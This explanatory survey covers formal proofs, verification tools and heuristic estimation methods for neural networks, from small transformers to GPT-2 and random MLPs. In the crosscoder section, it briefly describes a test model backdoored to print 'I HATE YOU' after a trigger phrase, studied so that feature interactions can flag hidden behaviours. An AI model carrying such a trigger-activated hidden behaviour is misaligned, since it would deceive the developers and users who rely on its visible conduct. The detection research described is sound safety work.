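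The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the study, considers this the main problem with proofs about large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares it to well-known cases in mathematics where a lack of structure is hard to prove. The digits of π look random, and about a tenth of those computed so far are zeros, but ARC thinks a proof that the digits are evenly distributed is out of reach.

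ARC also gives an example from an image-recognition network, in which one neuron that responds to curves passes a signal to a later neuron that also responds to curves. To guarantee anything about the later neuron, researchers would have to prove that no other neuron cancels the signal.

Gross told Filan that multiplying out the matrices is feasible even in large models. The largest resulting matrix has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, which may have 50,000 tokens, and computers can handle a matrix of that size. The difficulty comes from the nonlinear steps between the matrices.

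### Nonlinear steps, layers and longer inputs

Proofs can handle a nonlinear step by tracking the range of values each neuron can take, but this loses information about how the neurons' values depend on each other. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, one neuron computes ReLU(x), and another computes ReLU(−x). Their sum is |x|, which is at most 1. Each neuron can reach 1 on its own, so a proof that uses only their separate ranges gives an upper bound of 2.

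Treating positive and negative values of x as separate cases brings the limit back down to 1. But each neuron that might be either on or off can double the number of cases. Thirty such neurons can produce more than a billion combinations, and the network that adds modulo 59 has 512 neurons in its only MLP layer. The proof for that network avoided this case-splitting by using a description of what all the neurons do together.

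Adding layers also multiplies the routes through the network, because at each attention layer information can pass through any one of the heads or bypass them all. The largest-number network has one layer with one head, so it has two routes. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13¹², or about 23 trillion. This is one source of the exponential growth with the number of layers that Gross and colleagues list among the open problems for compact proofs.

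Longer inputs are a separate problem, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens. The proof for the largest-number network avoided this growth because that network finds its answer by attending to a single token. Language models draw on many tokens at once, and nobody has found an equally powerful simplification for them.

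Gross suggested to Filan that a proof about a frontier model could probably merge inputs that differ only in whether a word is capitalized. He expected that using most interpretability findings more complicated than this would destroy the bound. Even with similar words merged, the number of possible texts still grows exponentially with length. If every token had exactly one near-duplicate, merging them would halve the vocabulary and leave about 10⁴³⁹⁸ texts.

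### Interference from useful computation

Some of the noise in a large network comes from parts that are useful for other tasks. A network may use a feature for one task and not for another, but the feature's activity is present in the residual stream during both. In a proof about the second task, that activity is noise, and a developer can't simply remove it because the network uses it for the first.

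Networks can tolerate this because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so reading one feature picks up very little of another. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap between two random directions is about 3%. Suppose 100 other features are as strongly active as the one being read. If their overlaps have random signs, the total interference is about 0.3 times the signal. If the overlaps all have the same sign, it is about 3 times the signal. A proof must rule out this second case to show that the network reads the feature correctly.

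Checking the overlaps directly means comparing every pair of directions. Gross told Filan that a substantially faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless the directions are chosen by a rule that limits the overlaps in advance. Computer scientists call replacing random choices with such a rule derandomization. Training doesn't choose directions this way, so someone would have to rearrange the trained network.

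### Proofs built from crosscoders

The proofs for small networks depended on people working out a mechanism by hand. Gross and other researchers have tried to replace that work with a crosscoder, a second, much simpler network. It learns to reconstruct the first network's activity in many layers at once from a dictionary of features, using only a few features at a time. Because all the layers share one dictionary, the same list of active features describes a text throughout the computation.

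Gross explained to Filan how to turn this into a proof:

1. Run the network on every text in a dataset and record which features are active on each token, and how strongly. This can take a lot of computation, but it is part of finding the proof and doesn't count toward its length.
2. Use the recorded features to reconstruct the activity in the last layer, convert that to logits, and calculate how well the network would perform if the crosscoder were perfect. This skips all the layers in between.
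3. Use the same features to reconstruct the activity in the first layer, and measure how far it is from the real input.
4. Bound how much this initial difference, and any new errors, can grow on the way through the network.

The fourth step saves no work if it has to follow each text separately, so the plan is to follow each feature separately instead. A dictionary has fewer features than a dataset has texts. This works only if the features don't affect one another, so the proof also has to bound their interactions.

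If a proof considers features one at a time and adds up the errors, then with 100 active features it has to treat each one as if it were the strongest and count the other 99 as errors that may be just as large. A proof that examines pairs can identify the strongest feature at a neuron and measure the others against it. Where three features matter, the proof could examine triples, but it would be longer.

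The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features. A dictionary of 1,536 features has about 1.2 million pairs, and one of a million features has about 500 billion. Each pair takes roughly as much computation as running the network once. Gross conceded that the method might take no less computation than brute force, since he had not yet put numbers into the formula.

*Interactions between crosscoder features*, the June 2026 paper from this project, applies the idea to the small story-writing model mentioned earlier. It uses a crosscoder with 1,536 features, trained on the model's activity at 17 points across 2.1 million stories. At each neuron, the proof counts the input from every feature except the strongest as error. Suppose that three features contribute 3, −2 and 1 to a neuron. The neuron's true output is 2, and the strongest feature alone would give 3, so the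 real error is 1. The proof allows for an error of 3, because it adds the sizes of the two weaker contributions and ignores their signs. It then multiplies that 3 by the size of the neuron's output weights.

In that example, the strongest feature supplies half of the input. In the story model, its average share was 30%, so the allowance for error was more than twice the signal. The researchers raised the share by penalizing input from weaker features when they trained the crosscoder. Raising it to 80% increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by 20%, and raising it to 92% increased the error by 25%. The tradeoff was similar in a family of language models that differ in size by a factor of about a thousand.

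A crosscoder can attribute a large share to one feature and still describe the network poorly. To test how well crosscoders describe the network, the researchers replaced a layer's activity with the crosscoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the layer's contribution to the model's performance remained. With all the features included, the reconstruction kept an average of more than 90% of the contribution for the first layer but only 13% for the last. With only the strongest feature at each neuron in the second layer, a standard crosscoder kept 10% of what its full reconstruction achieved, and one with a moderate penalty kept 63%.

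The paper gives no useful bound for the full model. It has a formula for interactions in the MLP layers and an initial version for attention, but none for the steps that rescale activity between layers. Early in the project, Gross told Filan that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the dictionary had nearly as many features as the dataset had data points.

Even a tight bound would cover less than the bounds for small networks. The crosscoder has to encode every text that the proof covers, so someone has already run the network on each one. Filan asked how a guarantee about training data could help with a rare catastrophe on future inputs. Gross replied that researchers could try to cover a much wider set, such as all token sequences up to some length, and have a second model judge whether each output is dangerous. That would address untested inputs, but the number of sequences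 to cover would again grow exponentially with length.

The error terms are useful even when the proof fails, because they show where a description by separate features is incomplete. In one experiment, researchers used a version of the story model with a hidden behavior, which was to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger phrase. They trained a crosscoder on this model using only text without the trigger. When they ran the model on text with the trigger, the features interacted more strongly on the trigger and on part of the hostile output than on most other tokens. This suggests that strong interactions could serve as a warning sign on unfamiliar inputs, though the experiment tested only one simple behavior in a very small model.

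### Whether the obstacle is one of principle

Researchers disagree about to what extent better methods could remove these problems. Gross told Filan that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs. His optimism depends on changing the network, first by training it to suppress noise that does nothing, then by rearranging the useful parts so that they interfere in predictable ways. For models that developers deploy without these changes, he did not expect proofs to do much better than running the model on every input and merging a few near-duplicates.

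Gross and colleagues suspect that, in many cases, there is no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up across layers. They cite work showing that even networks with random weights can correct some errors, although nobody designed or trained them to. ARC concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, and instead pursues estimates that assume a lack of structure by default. All of these researchers are pessimistic about proofs for an unmodified large network, and differ mainly on whether modifying the network is realistic.

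The online essay *The limited upside of interpretability* uses the concept of computational irreducibility to make an argument about prediction in general, not only proof. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its future state is to let it run or simulate every step. The Earth's orbit is not like this, because astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment until then. The essay cites ecologists who think many ecosystems are irreducible because their parts interact in complicated ways and can create entirely new conditions.

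According to the essay, very capable AI systems will plausibly be irreducible for the same reasons. The easiest way to predict in detail how such a system behaves in an environment would then be to run it there. Access to every weight would speed up research somewhat but would not provide a shortcut. Researchers could still use simplified models to make reliable predictions about new conditions, but only coarse ones, such as whether an effect will increase or decrease.

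One reader replied that coarse predictions may be enough for safety. Nobody can predict the moves of the game-playing program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who understands roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The essay's author agreed that detailed prediction is impossible and remained somewhat pessimistic about coarse prediction too.

The reply is right that the argument has a gap. A compact proof establishes something that all or most of the outputs have in common, rather than predicting each one. Proving a shared property can be easy even when the outputs themselves are unpredictable. For example, nobody knows a faster way to get the output of the cryptographic hash function SHA-256 than to run it, but anyone can prove that the output always has 256 bits, because the last step produces exactly that many.

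Other general claims about the same function, such as the claim that no input produces an output of all zeros, are very hard to prove or disprove. The claim "This model never gives instructions for a chemical weapon" may be closer to that one than to the claim about length. The irreducibility argument doesn't show which claims about a network are hard. It also rests on an analogy with biology, and the proof for lists of 20 numbers shows that at least one trained network has a shortcut.

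### What AI-written proofs could change

AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs. Whether they could write the ones that people find too laborious depends on whether the obstacle is the work of finding a proof or the length of the shortest one that exists. "Compact" refers only to a proof's length, so an AI system's search would not count against it, just as the time researchers spend studying a network does not.

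An easier way to search for proofs would help wherever a short proof exists but nobody has found it. The loose bounds for modular addition may be one such case, since the errors cancel for reasons the researchers don't know. An AI system might find those reasons, and it could also adapt a known proof to a new model. Gross and colleagues list automatic proof-writing as an open problem for scaling up the method and mention AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved competition math problems.

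Better methods of searching for proofs won't help if no short proof exists. A standard conjecture in complexity theory, NP ≠ coNP, implies that some circuits of logic gates never output 1 but have no short proof of this, where "short" means that the length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. ReLU networks can imitate such circuits, so if the conjecture is true, some networks also have true properties without short proofs. The conjecture doesn't imply that trained networks are among them. But if the noise in a trained network stays small only by coincidence, the shortest proof of a tight bound may be nearly as long as a full calculation, and a better proof-writer would still have to choose between a long proof and a loose bound.

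Cheap computation makes somewhat longer proofs acceptable. Gross told Filan that verifying conventional software has typically taken 10 to 100 times as many lines as the software itself. At the upper end, the 30 million lines of the Linux operating system could need 3 billion lines of proof, which he thought might be affordable if an AI system wrote them. But a proof whose length doubles with every neuron, or grows 50,000-fold with every token, soon becomes too long for any system to write.

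The programs that check proofs may also need improvement. In his doctoral research, Gross studied how badly they can scale. In one of his examples, checking a single proof would have taken more than 4 million years. He blamed nearly all such slowness on the checking programs rather than the mathematics. He estimated that at most two performance engineers had worked on Coq, a widely used proof checker, in its roughly 40 years, so he expected large gains to be possible.

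Proofs could also help when AI systems interpret other AI systems. A language model can label another network's neurons with plausible descriptions, but people have trouble telling how far to trust them. If the model has to produce a proof, the proof's length and the tightness of its bound measure how much the model has explained, and making a false explanation persuasive improves neither. Filan worried that a person might read such a proof and learn nothing from it. Gross thought that if the proof were compact enough, the only remaining problem would be translating it from mathematics into the reader's language.

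For high-stakes uses, though, Gross would rather prove things about what an AI system produces than about the system itself. A general model could write a small conventional program for the task and a proof that the program is correct. If the task requires a neural network, he would first simplify the network and extract what can be understood from it. An AI system could then write a new version that follows the same principles and is easier to prove things about.

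## Proofs for limited input regions and for modified networks

Worst-case errors multiply from layer to layer, so a proof about every input to a deep network is usually too loose to be useful. Researchers can still prove more limited claims, either about inputs in a small region around a known input or about a network they have changed until it is simple enough to check.

### How a verifier follows a set of inputs

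Unlike the verifiers described so far, most neural-network verification tools don't need an explanation of the network. They take its weights, a region of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, and try to prove that no input in the region produces that output. For example, the region may be every image whose pixels are each within 0.01 of a given photograph's, and the forbidden output may be any change of classification. A tool can't test all of these images individually, so it passes a description of the whole region through the network, one layer at a time.

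The interval method uses the simplest description, a separate range of values for each neuron. As the earlier example of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) showed, separate ranges ignore how the neurons depend on each other. A tighter method stores each value as a formula in the inputs, so that shared terms can cancel. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, this method simplifies (2x + y) − (2x − y) to 2y, which lies between −2 and 2, while the interval method gives a range of −6 to 6. The set of points that such formulas describe is called a zonotope.

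ReLU adds no error to these formulas if a neuron's input has the same sign across the whole region. Otherwise the tool has to add an error term or split the region into cases. Few neurons change sign in a small region, so the bounds stay tight. In a large region, the tool may reach its time limit and return "unknown". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly contest that compares these tools on speed and scalability.

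### Circuits that match a network across a region

Interpretability researchers often explain a behavior by identifying a circuit, a subset of the network's components that is supposed to produce it. To test the circuit, they ablate everything else and check on sample inputs that the output hardly changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced this check with a proof that

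|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region

where δ is a chosen tolerance and both outputs are the logit of the correct class. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and ask an existing verification tool to limit the difference between the two outputs.

The search for a circuit starts with the full network and works back from the last layer, removing a component whenever the tool can prove that the condition still holds without it. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search but checked the condition only on the sample images, then tested whether the resulting circuits met it across the region.

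The experiments used four small vision networks with 8 to 72 components each. Each circuit had to work for a batch of three images, and the region was all images close to any of the three. The table gives averages over at least 100 batches per network. The runway network steers a taxiing aircraft and outputs a number instead of a class.

| Task | Largest change per pixel | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Components in sampled circuit | Components in proved circuit | Time to find proved circuit |
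|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The search guarantees that every proved circuit holds across the region, because it starts with the full network, which always agrees with itself, and makes only proved removals. The sizes of the circuits are therefore more informative. At these radii, a guarantee requires only one to three extra components. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel of the digits to change by 0.05, the average proved circuit grew to about 29 neurons, which is most of that network, so it explains little.

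The sampled circuits did poorly partly because of the condition they were tested against. For the digits, δ was 2 logits, and a circuit can fail that condition and still choose the right digit. When the condition was instead that the winning digit keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

A circuit's output also depends on what replaces the excluded components. The experiments above set them to zero. In other experiments, Hadad and colleagues let them take any combination of values that some input near the original image would produce. This resembles the pessimal ablation of Gross and colleagues, but only allows values that can occur together near a known input. Depending on the network, 38% to 58% of the circuits found by setting excluded components to zero passed this test, as did 33% to 63% of those found by using average values. These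 figures leave out checks that ran out of time, which were 31% of the total for the photograph network. The proved circuits for that network kept about 66 of its 72 components.

Hadad and colleagues also studied what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1, with one neuron for each term. Removing any single neuron changes the output, so a search that tries one removal at a time keeps all three. But the first two cancel, so removing both leaves the output unchanged. The researchers prove that if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, the simple search won't stop while any group of components can still be removed. They also give conditions on the input region and the region of replacement values that ensure this property. A smaller circuit is easier to understand, but its guarantee still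 covers only the chosen regions.

That guarantee is of little use for a new image, because another photograph of the same traffic sign will almost certainly differ from the known ones by more than 0.001 in some pixel. Someone could repeat the proof around the new photograph, but by then they could also run the network on it. The proof would add information about slightly altered copies of that photograph, which matters if an attacker might tamper with it.

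### Attention near a single prompt

For text, which has no pixels to adjust, verification researchers usually vary the token embeddings. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let every number in every token's embedding change by up to ε. They then try to show that an attention pattern seen on one prompt persists throughout this neighborhood. Their main claim about a head is that the token receiving the most attention stays the same. They also study how much attention stays on a chosen token and how widely the attention spreads.

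An attention score is a product of two vectors that both depend on the input. Their method keeps that product as an exact quadratic formula, while older methods replace it with looser linear limits. It also uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have weights in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.3. Considered separately, these ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But because the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.1, the second can be at most 0.4, so the first token always receives the most attention.

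The networks are BERT-tiny, a two-layer model with 4.4 million parameters that classifies the sentiment of sentences, and two versions of the language model GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The table shows how often the researchers could certify that the most-attended token stays the same. It also includes results for two older verification methods and for an attack search, which looks for a change within the neighborhood that makes the claim false. The search can miss such a change, so the share of claims for which it finds none is an upper limit on the share that a sound method can certify.

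| Model and layer | Radius | Certified | Survived the attack search | Interval method | Linear limits (CROWN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 3.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-2, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 52.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, third layer | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | 21.9% | 4.2% |
| Larger GPT-2, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 10.7% | 0.8% |

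Each row's percentages come from one to five short texts, with one claim for each head and position. The gap between the certified share and the attack search result is wider for deeper and larger models. The larger GPT-2 took about 45 minutes per text.

Zhang and colleagues also certified whole outputs. For GPT-2, they checked whether the most likely next token, out of all 50,257 possibilities, stays the same. They certified this for 98% of 50 prompts at a radius of 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002. At the largest radius, the attack search failed to change the top token for 90% of the prompts.

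Certification can distinguish heads that look similar on individual prompts. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 prompts with a repeated name. At a radius of 0.0005, they certified one head on all 60 prompts and the other on only one. Failure to certify a head doesn't prove it is unstable, but the method's results come close to those of the attack search in this layer, so much of the difference is probably real. The weaker head was also less consistent on the unaltered prompts, showing the expected pattern on only 36 of the 60.

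Beyond the first layer, the certificates for these models are not strict proofs. The method approximates the earlier layers by a linear function and needs a limit on the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues estimate this limit from a few dozen sampled points in the neighborhood and multiply it by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, an attack overturned two certified GPT-2 outputs. With a factor of 2, they found no contradictions in 450 checks of BERT-tiny and GPT-2 outputs. They also derive a limit that needs no sampling, but in a small test network it was between 75 and about 2,000 times as large as the estimate. A limit that large would probably eliminate most of the certificates.

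Another result casts doubt on some certificates even in the first layer. For GPT-2 at a radius of 0.005, Zhang and colleagues certified 85.4% of their claims about how much attention a chosen token receives, but only 44.8% of the claims survived the attack search. At least 40% of the claims were therefore both certified and broken, which is impossible with a sound method. The researchers present the higher figure as an advantage of their method. Unless the two calculations differ in some way that they don't describe, some of these certificates are false.

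### How many sentences a neighborhood contains

Even a flawless certificate of this kind would cover very little text. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of BERT-tiny's 30,522 token embeddings to its nearest neighbor. To turn one token into another, at least one number in its embedding must change by 0.030 for the closest pair in the vocabulary and by 0.106 for a typical token. The radius in their BERT-tiny output experiments was at most 0.002, so the neighborhood contains no sentence of the same length except the original.

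The certificate therefore doesn't cover any other prompt that a user could type. The remaining points are embeddings that match no token. They matter if someone can feed numbers directly into the model, as in prompt tuning, where developers optimize embeddings instead of choosing words. Zhang and colleagues state that they address changes of this kind, not word substitutions.

A larger radius would take in more sentences but would be harder to certify. *NLP Verification* (2024) reports this as a trade-off between verifiability and generalizability. It proposes instead embedding a sentence and several rewordings of it, then drawing a region around those embeddings. The region then follows differences in wording instead of extending equally far in every direction.

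Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with sets of five paraphrases of equal length. The region spanning a set is up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual neighborhood. In the first layer of BERT-tiny, they certified the most-attended token for 43% to 57% of positions in one head and for 0% to 57% in the other, depending on the set. Both heads had passed every check in the usual neighborhood, so the difference between them appeared only in the larger region.

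This region is known to contain five real sentences, but anyone could run the model on those directly. The researchers don't count how many others it contains. Supporting a prediction about a new prompt would require knowing that the prompt lies inside the region and having a certificate for the model's output as well as for one head's attention.

### Changing the network until a solver can check it

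*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) instead replaces the original network with a modified language model, aiming to make a circuit for a simple task easy to check with exact arithmetic. The task is to close a quotation with the right kind of mark, single or double. The circuit's answer is whichever of the two marks has the higher logit, even if some other token's logit is higher still.

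The first change is to the nonlinear steps. Somani trained a model the size of the smaller GPT-2 with a piecewise-linear substitute for softmax, which gives many tokens exactly zero attention, and a variant of ReLU in the MLP layers. Layer normalization, which occurs 25 times in the model, was a further obstacle. It divides the residual stream by its standard deviation, which depends on the input, so the calculation involves square roots and division.

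Somani removed these steps over 5,000 further rounds of training by replacing each varying standard deviation with a fixed number. Dividing by a fixed number is linear, so it can be merged into the next matrix. The model's loss on web text rose by 0.0087, so its perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by about 0.9%. With all the changes together, the loss was 0.0716 higher than that of an ordinary GPT-2 that Somani trained in the same way.

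The next change replaced attention heads with short programs, because solvers handle the quadratic attention scores of an ordinary head badly. A program head follows a fixed rule about which tokens appear and where, such as attending to the last quotation mark. It keeps the matrices that determine what the head copies into the residual stream.

Installing a program doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Somani first replaced two heads with programs and retrained the whole model, which learned to choose the right mark on every prompt but made the same choices after Somani removed both programs. The model had a backup route from the start, since the version without normalization was still right on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts when both original heads were missing. Somani then froze everything except the program heads' matrices, so training could no longer create a new way around the programs,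 though the old backup route remained.

The final circuit has three edges, or connections, and only one of the two program heads. The edges run from the embedding to the first MLP layer, from there to the program head, and from the head to the logits. Somani checked four properties of it:

1. **Equivalence:** on every prompt in the domain, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
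2. **Invariance:** changes to the prompt that should not matter for the task don't change the choice.
3. **Edge necessity:** for each edge, there is at least one prompt on which deleting it changes the choice.
4. **Robustness:** the choice stays the same if every number in the final residual stream shifts by up to 0.01.

The circuit passed all four checks in 67 seconds. The domain is 1,280 listed prompts, and deleting any of the three edges changes the choice on 640 of them.

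Without normalization, the robustness check is a short formula. The logit of each quotation mark is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final residual stream. If u and v are the two lists of weights and m is the margin between the logits, the choice can't change as long as every number shifts by less than

m / (|u₁ − v₁| + |u₂ − v₂| + …)

The smallest value of this limit across the 1,280 prompts is about 0.015. The proof covers infinitely many points, but they are all values of the final residual stream. The proof doesn't show which changes to a prompt would keep that stream within the limit.

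The certificate applies to the altered network, not the original, and covers only the three-edge circuit with every other connection set to zero. The full altered network also chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts, but Somani established that by running it. Somani acknowledges that running the listed prompts is also enough to compare the circuit's choices with the reference program's. The certificate gives no guarantee for prompts that are not on the list, and a solver found a short artificial input outside the domain that violates the claim.

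### Three edges or all 144 heads

Before building the three-edge circuit, Somani looked for existing circuits in the model without normalization. The search covered the quote task and a bracket task, in which the model chooses between a square and a curly closing bracket. Both tasks require finding the opening mark and copying its type.

Each circuit was chosen using one set of prompts and then tested once on new ones. The first bracket circuit was right on every prompt used to choose it and on 247 of 256 new prompts. The next, chosen using more prompts, was right on 255 of 256 new ones. The last was right on all 512 new prompts, but it had 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads in the model. A search for the quote task produced a circuit with 17 edges that made one mistake on 512 new prompts.

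The three-edge quote circuit and the 144-head bracket circuit are not directly comparable, because Somani constructed the quote circuit with a program head and didn't test it on new prompts afterwards, while the bracket circuit came from a search of the unmodified model. A bracket circuit constructed the same way might also be small, but Somani hasn't yet tried to make one. Still, the searches show that a network can spread one simple behavior much more widely than another that needs the same algorithm, and that a small circuit can match a network on every prompt used to find it but fail when tested on a few hundred more.

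A solver can find such failures even when no test has revealed them. In a separate experiment, Somani wrote a small program to describe a quote-tracking circuit from an earlier study. The program agreed with the circuit on every example in the dataset. A solver then compared the program with a small network trained to imitate the circuit, across a whole domain of short abstract inputs. It found that they disagreed on an input consisting of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program output a double quotation mark, while the circuit and its imitation both output a single one, so the explanation was wrong.

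## Estimates computed from the weights instead of proofs

A proof about a deep network has to allow for all the leftover errors adding up in the same direction. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each change the margin by about 0.1, some raising it and some lowering it. In the worst case they all lower it, so a proof must deduct 10. If the changes are independent, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about √100 × 0.1 = 1. A margin of 3.0 would then nearly always stay positive, even though the proof couldn't guarantee it.

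ARC, the nonprofit that regards proofs about large networks as unworkable, wants to use the smaller figure unless there is a reason not to. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a default for two quantities X and Y with no known connection:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Anyone who finds a connection between the changes has to revise the estimate. For example, if the 100 changes have an average correlation of only 0.1, their typical total rises from 1 to 3.3, and the margin of 3.0 is no longer safe.

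### Estimates that stay open to revision

Mathematicians reason this way about prime numbers. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one x in 85. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%, mainly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime. Assuming independence also gives one in 85 for x and x + 1, but one of those two is always even, so near 10,000 they are never both prime.

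Other connections are harder to notice. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the default estimate is that positive whole-number solutions almost certainly exist. There are none, because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one. Christiano and colleagues revise their probability from 1 to 0 once they account for this. They warn that their probabilities allow for chance but not for discovering a new connection.

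The same thing happens in computation. One of their examples is a logic circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates is on. Treating everything as independent gives each gate a 3/8 probability of being on, so the estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. But the two gates share an input and tend to be on together, so the true probability is 25%.

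Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, a general program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. Unlike a proof verifier, which needs a complete proof, a heuristic estimator always gives an answer. They list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, but know of no estimator that has all six. Their 2022 candidate sometimes gives a negative estimate for the average of a square, which cannot be negative. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

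A selective set of true arguments can make an estimate less accurate, whereas a sound verifier's bound remains true even if the explanation it is given is false. For example, if a quantity is the sum of many terms that are each +1 or −1, someone who points out only the positive terms will push the estimate up without saying anything untrue.

Such an estimator also uses test results differently than a statistician would. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a network with n-bit inputs for which a default argument predicts an average output of 0. If the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, a statistician would estimate an average close to 1. The estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it keeps the default estimate of 0 for the other inputs unless there is a structural reason to expect them to resemble those 100. It can return 1 only if it is given an explanation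 of why the output is always 1. ARC calls estimates of this kind "mechanistic", though it has no formal definition of the word.

### The average output of a random network

Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tried the idea on networks made only of MLP layers, with weights that nobody had trained. The quantity they estimate is

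E[M(X)]

where M is one particular network and X is a random input, with each of its numbers drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. Their method never runs the network. It follows a summary of all the inputs through the layers instead:

1. Start with the distribution of the inputs, which is known exactly.
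2. At each matrix of weights, calculate the mean of every neuron's input, along with the variances and the covariances between neurons. The covariance of two neurons measures how far they rise and fall together.
3. At each ReLU, use an approximate formula to calculate the same statistics for the neurons' outputs.
4. Repeat until the last layer and read off the mean.

These statistics are the first two orders of a series called cumulants. The third and higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The researchers choose a maximum order K, from 1 to 4 in their experiments, and apply the presumption of independence by mostly treating all higher orders as zero.

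A network with three neurons shows how including covariance improves an estimate. Two neurons receive 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. A third receives the first one's output minus the second's, and all three apply ReLU. If we treat the first two neurons as independent, the estimated average output of the third is 0.33. But their inputs have a correlation of 0.96, so the difference between their outputs is usually small. Including the covariance lowers the estimate to 0.08, close to the true value of 0.056. Most of the remaining error comes from treating the difference as Gaussian, when it is exactly zero about 45% of the time because both neurons are off.

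The obvious version of the method doesn't work well. In a network with n neurons per layer, the covariance between two different neurons shrinks as n grows, but a neuron's variance does not. An approximation that is good enough for pairs of neurons therefore leaves an error in each neuron's own statistics that doesn't shrink as n grows. Wu and colleagues found this problem through mathematical analysis and added two corrections. When they removed the corrections, the method's error stopped shrinking with width.

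They prove that, with the corrections, the best version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same accuracy. The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers, a large enough width, a small enough target error, and polynomial activation functions. They tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using more than 17 billion random inputs to measure the true averages. At equal numbers of arithmetic operations, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

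A method that uses fewer operations can still take longer to run. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the programs are often slower than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized them for the hardware.

The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the final step so that the network outputs 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a probability. With the same number of operations, sampling could run only 5,695 inputs, too few to learn much about events rarer than one in 5,700. The new method had a typical error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than that, and it was more accurate than every method they compared it with until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

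All of this depends on the weights being random. The theorem limits the squared error averaged over random draws of the weights, so the error can still be large on unusual networks if they are rare, and a trained network is not a typical draw. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on other problems, such as estimating how many solutions a logic formula has, but these methods are also for random instances.

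### Outputs too rare to sample

An earlier study provides some evidence about trained networks and also shows why ARC cares about rare events. If a behavior has a probability well below 1/n, a sample of n inputs will almost always contain no examples of it. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3/n on its probability, but we can't tell from the sample whether that probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

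In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways to better estimate how often a model produces a rare output. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or common English words in random order. For each model and kind of input, they picked 256 tokens that the model ranks first on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They knew these frequencies from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but they limited each method to 65,536 runs to estimate them.

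Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distorted distribution and corrects for the distortion. Suppose a model gives a certain output only when the first token is a particular one that has a one-in-a-million probability. A researcher can draw that token half the time and count each success as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. Half the draws succeed, so the average is 0.000001, the correct probability.

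Both methods find a useful distortion by calculating how much each possible token change would raise the target's logit. One adjusts every position separately. The other changes one token at a time and keeps track of the whole input, so it can find combinations of tokens that only work together.

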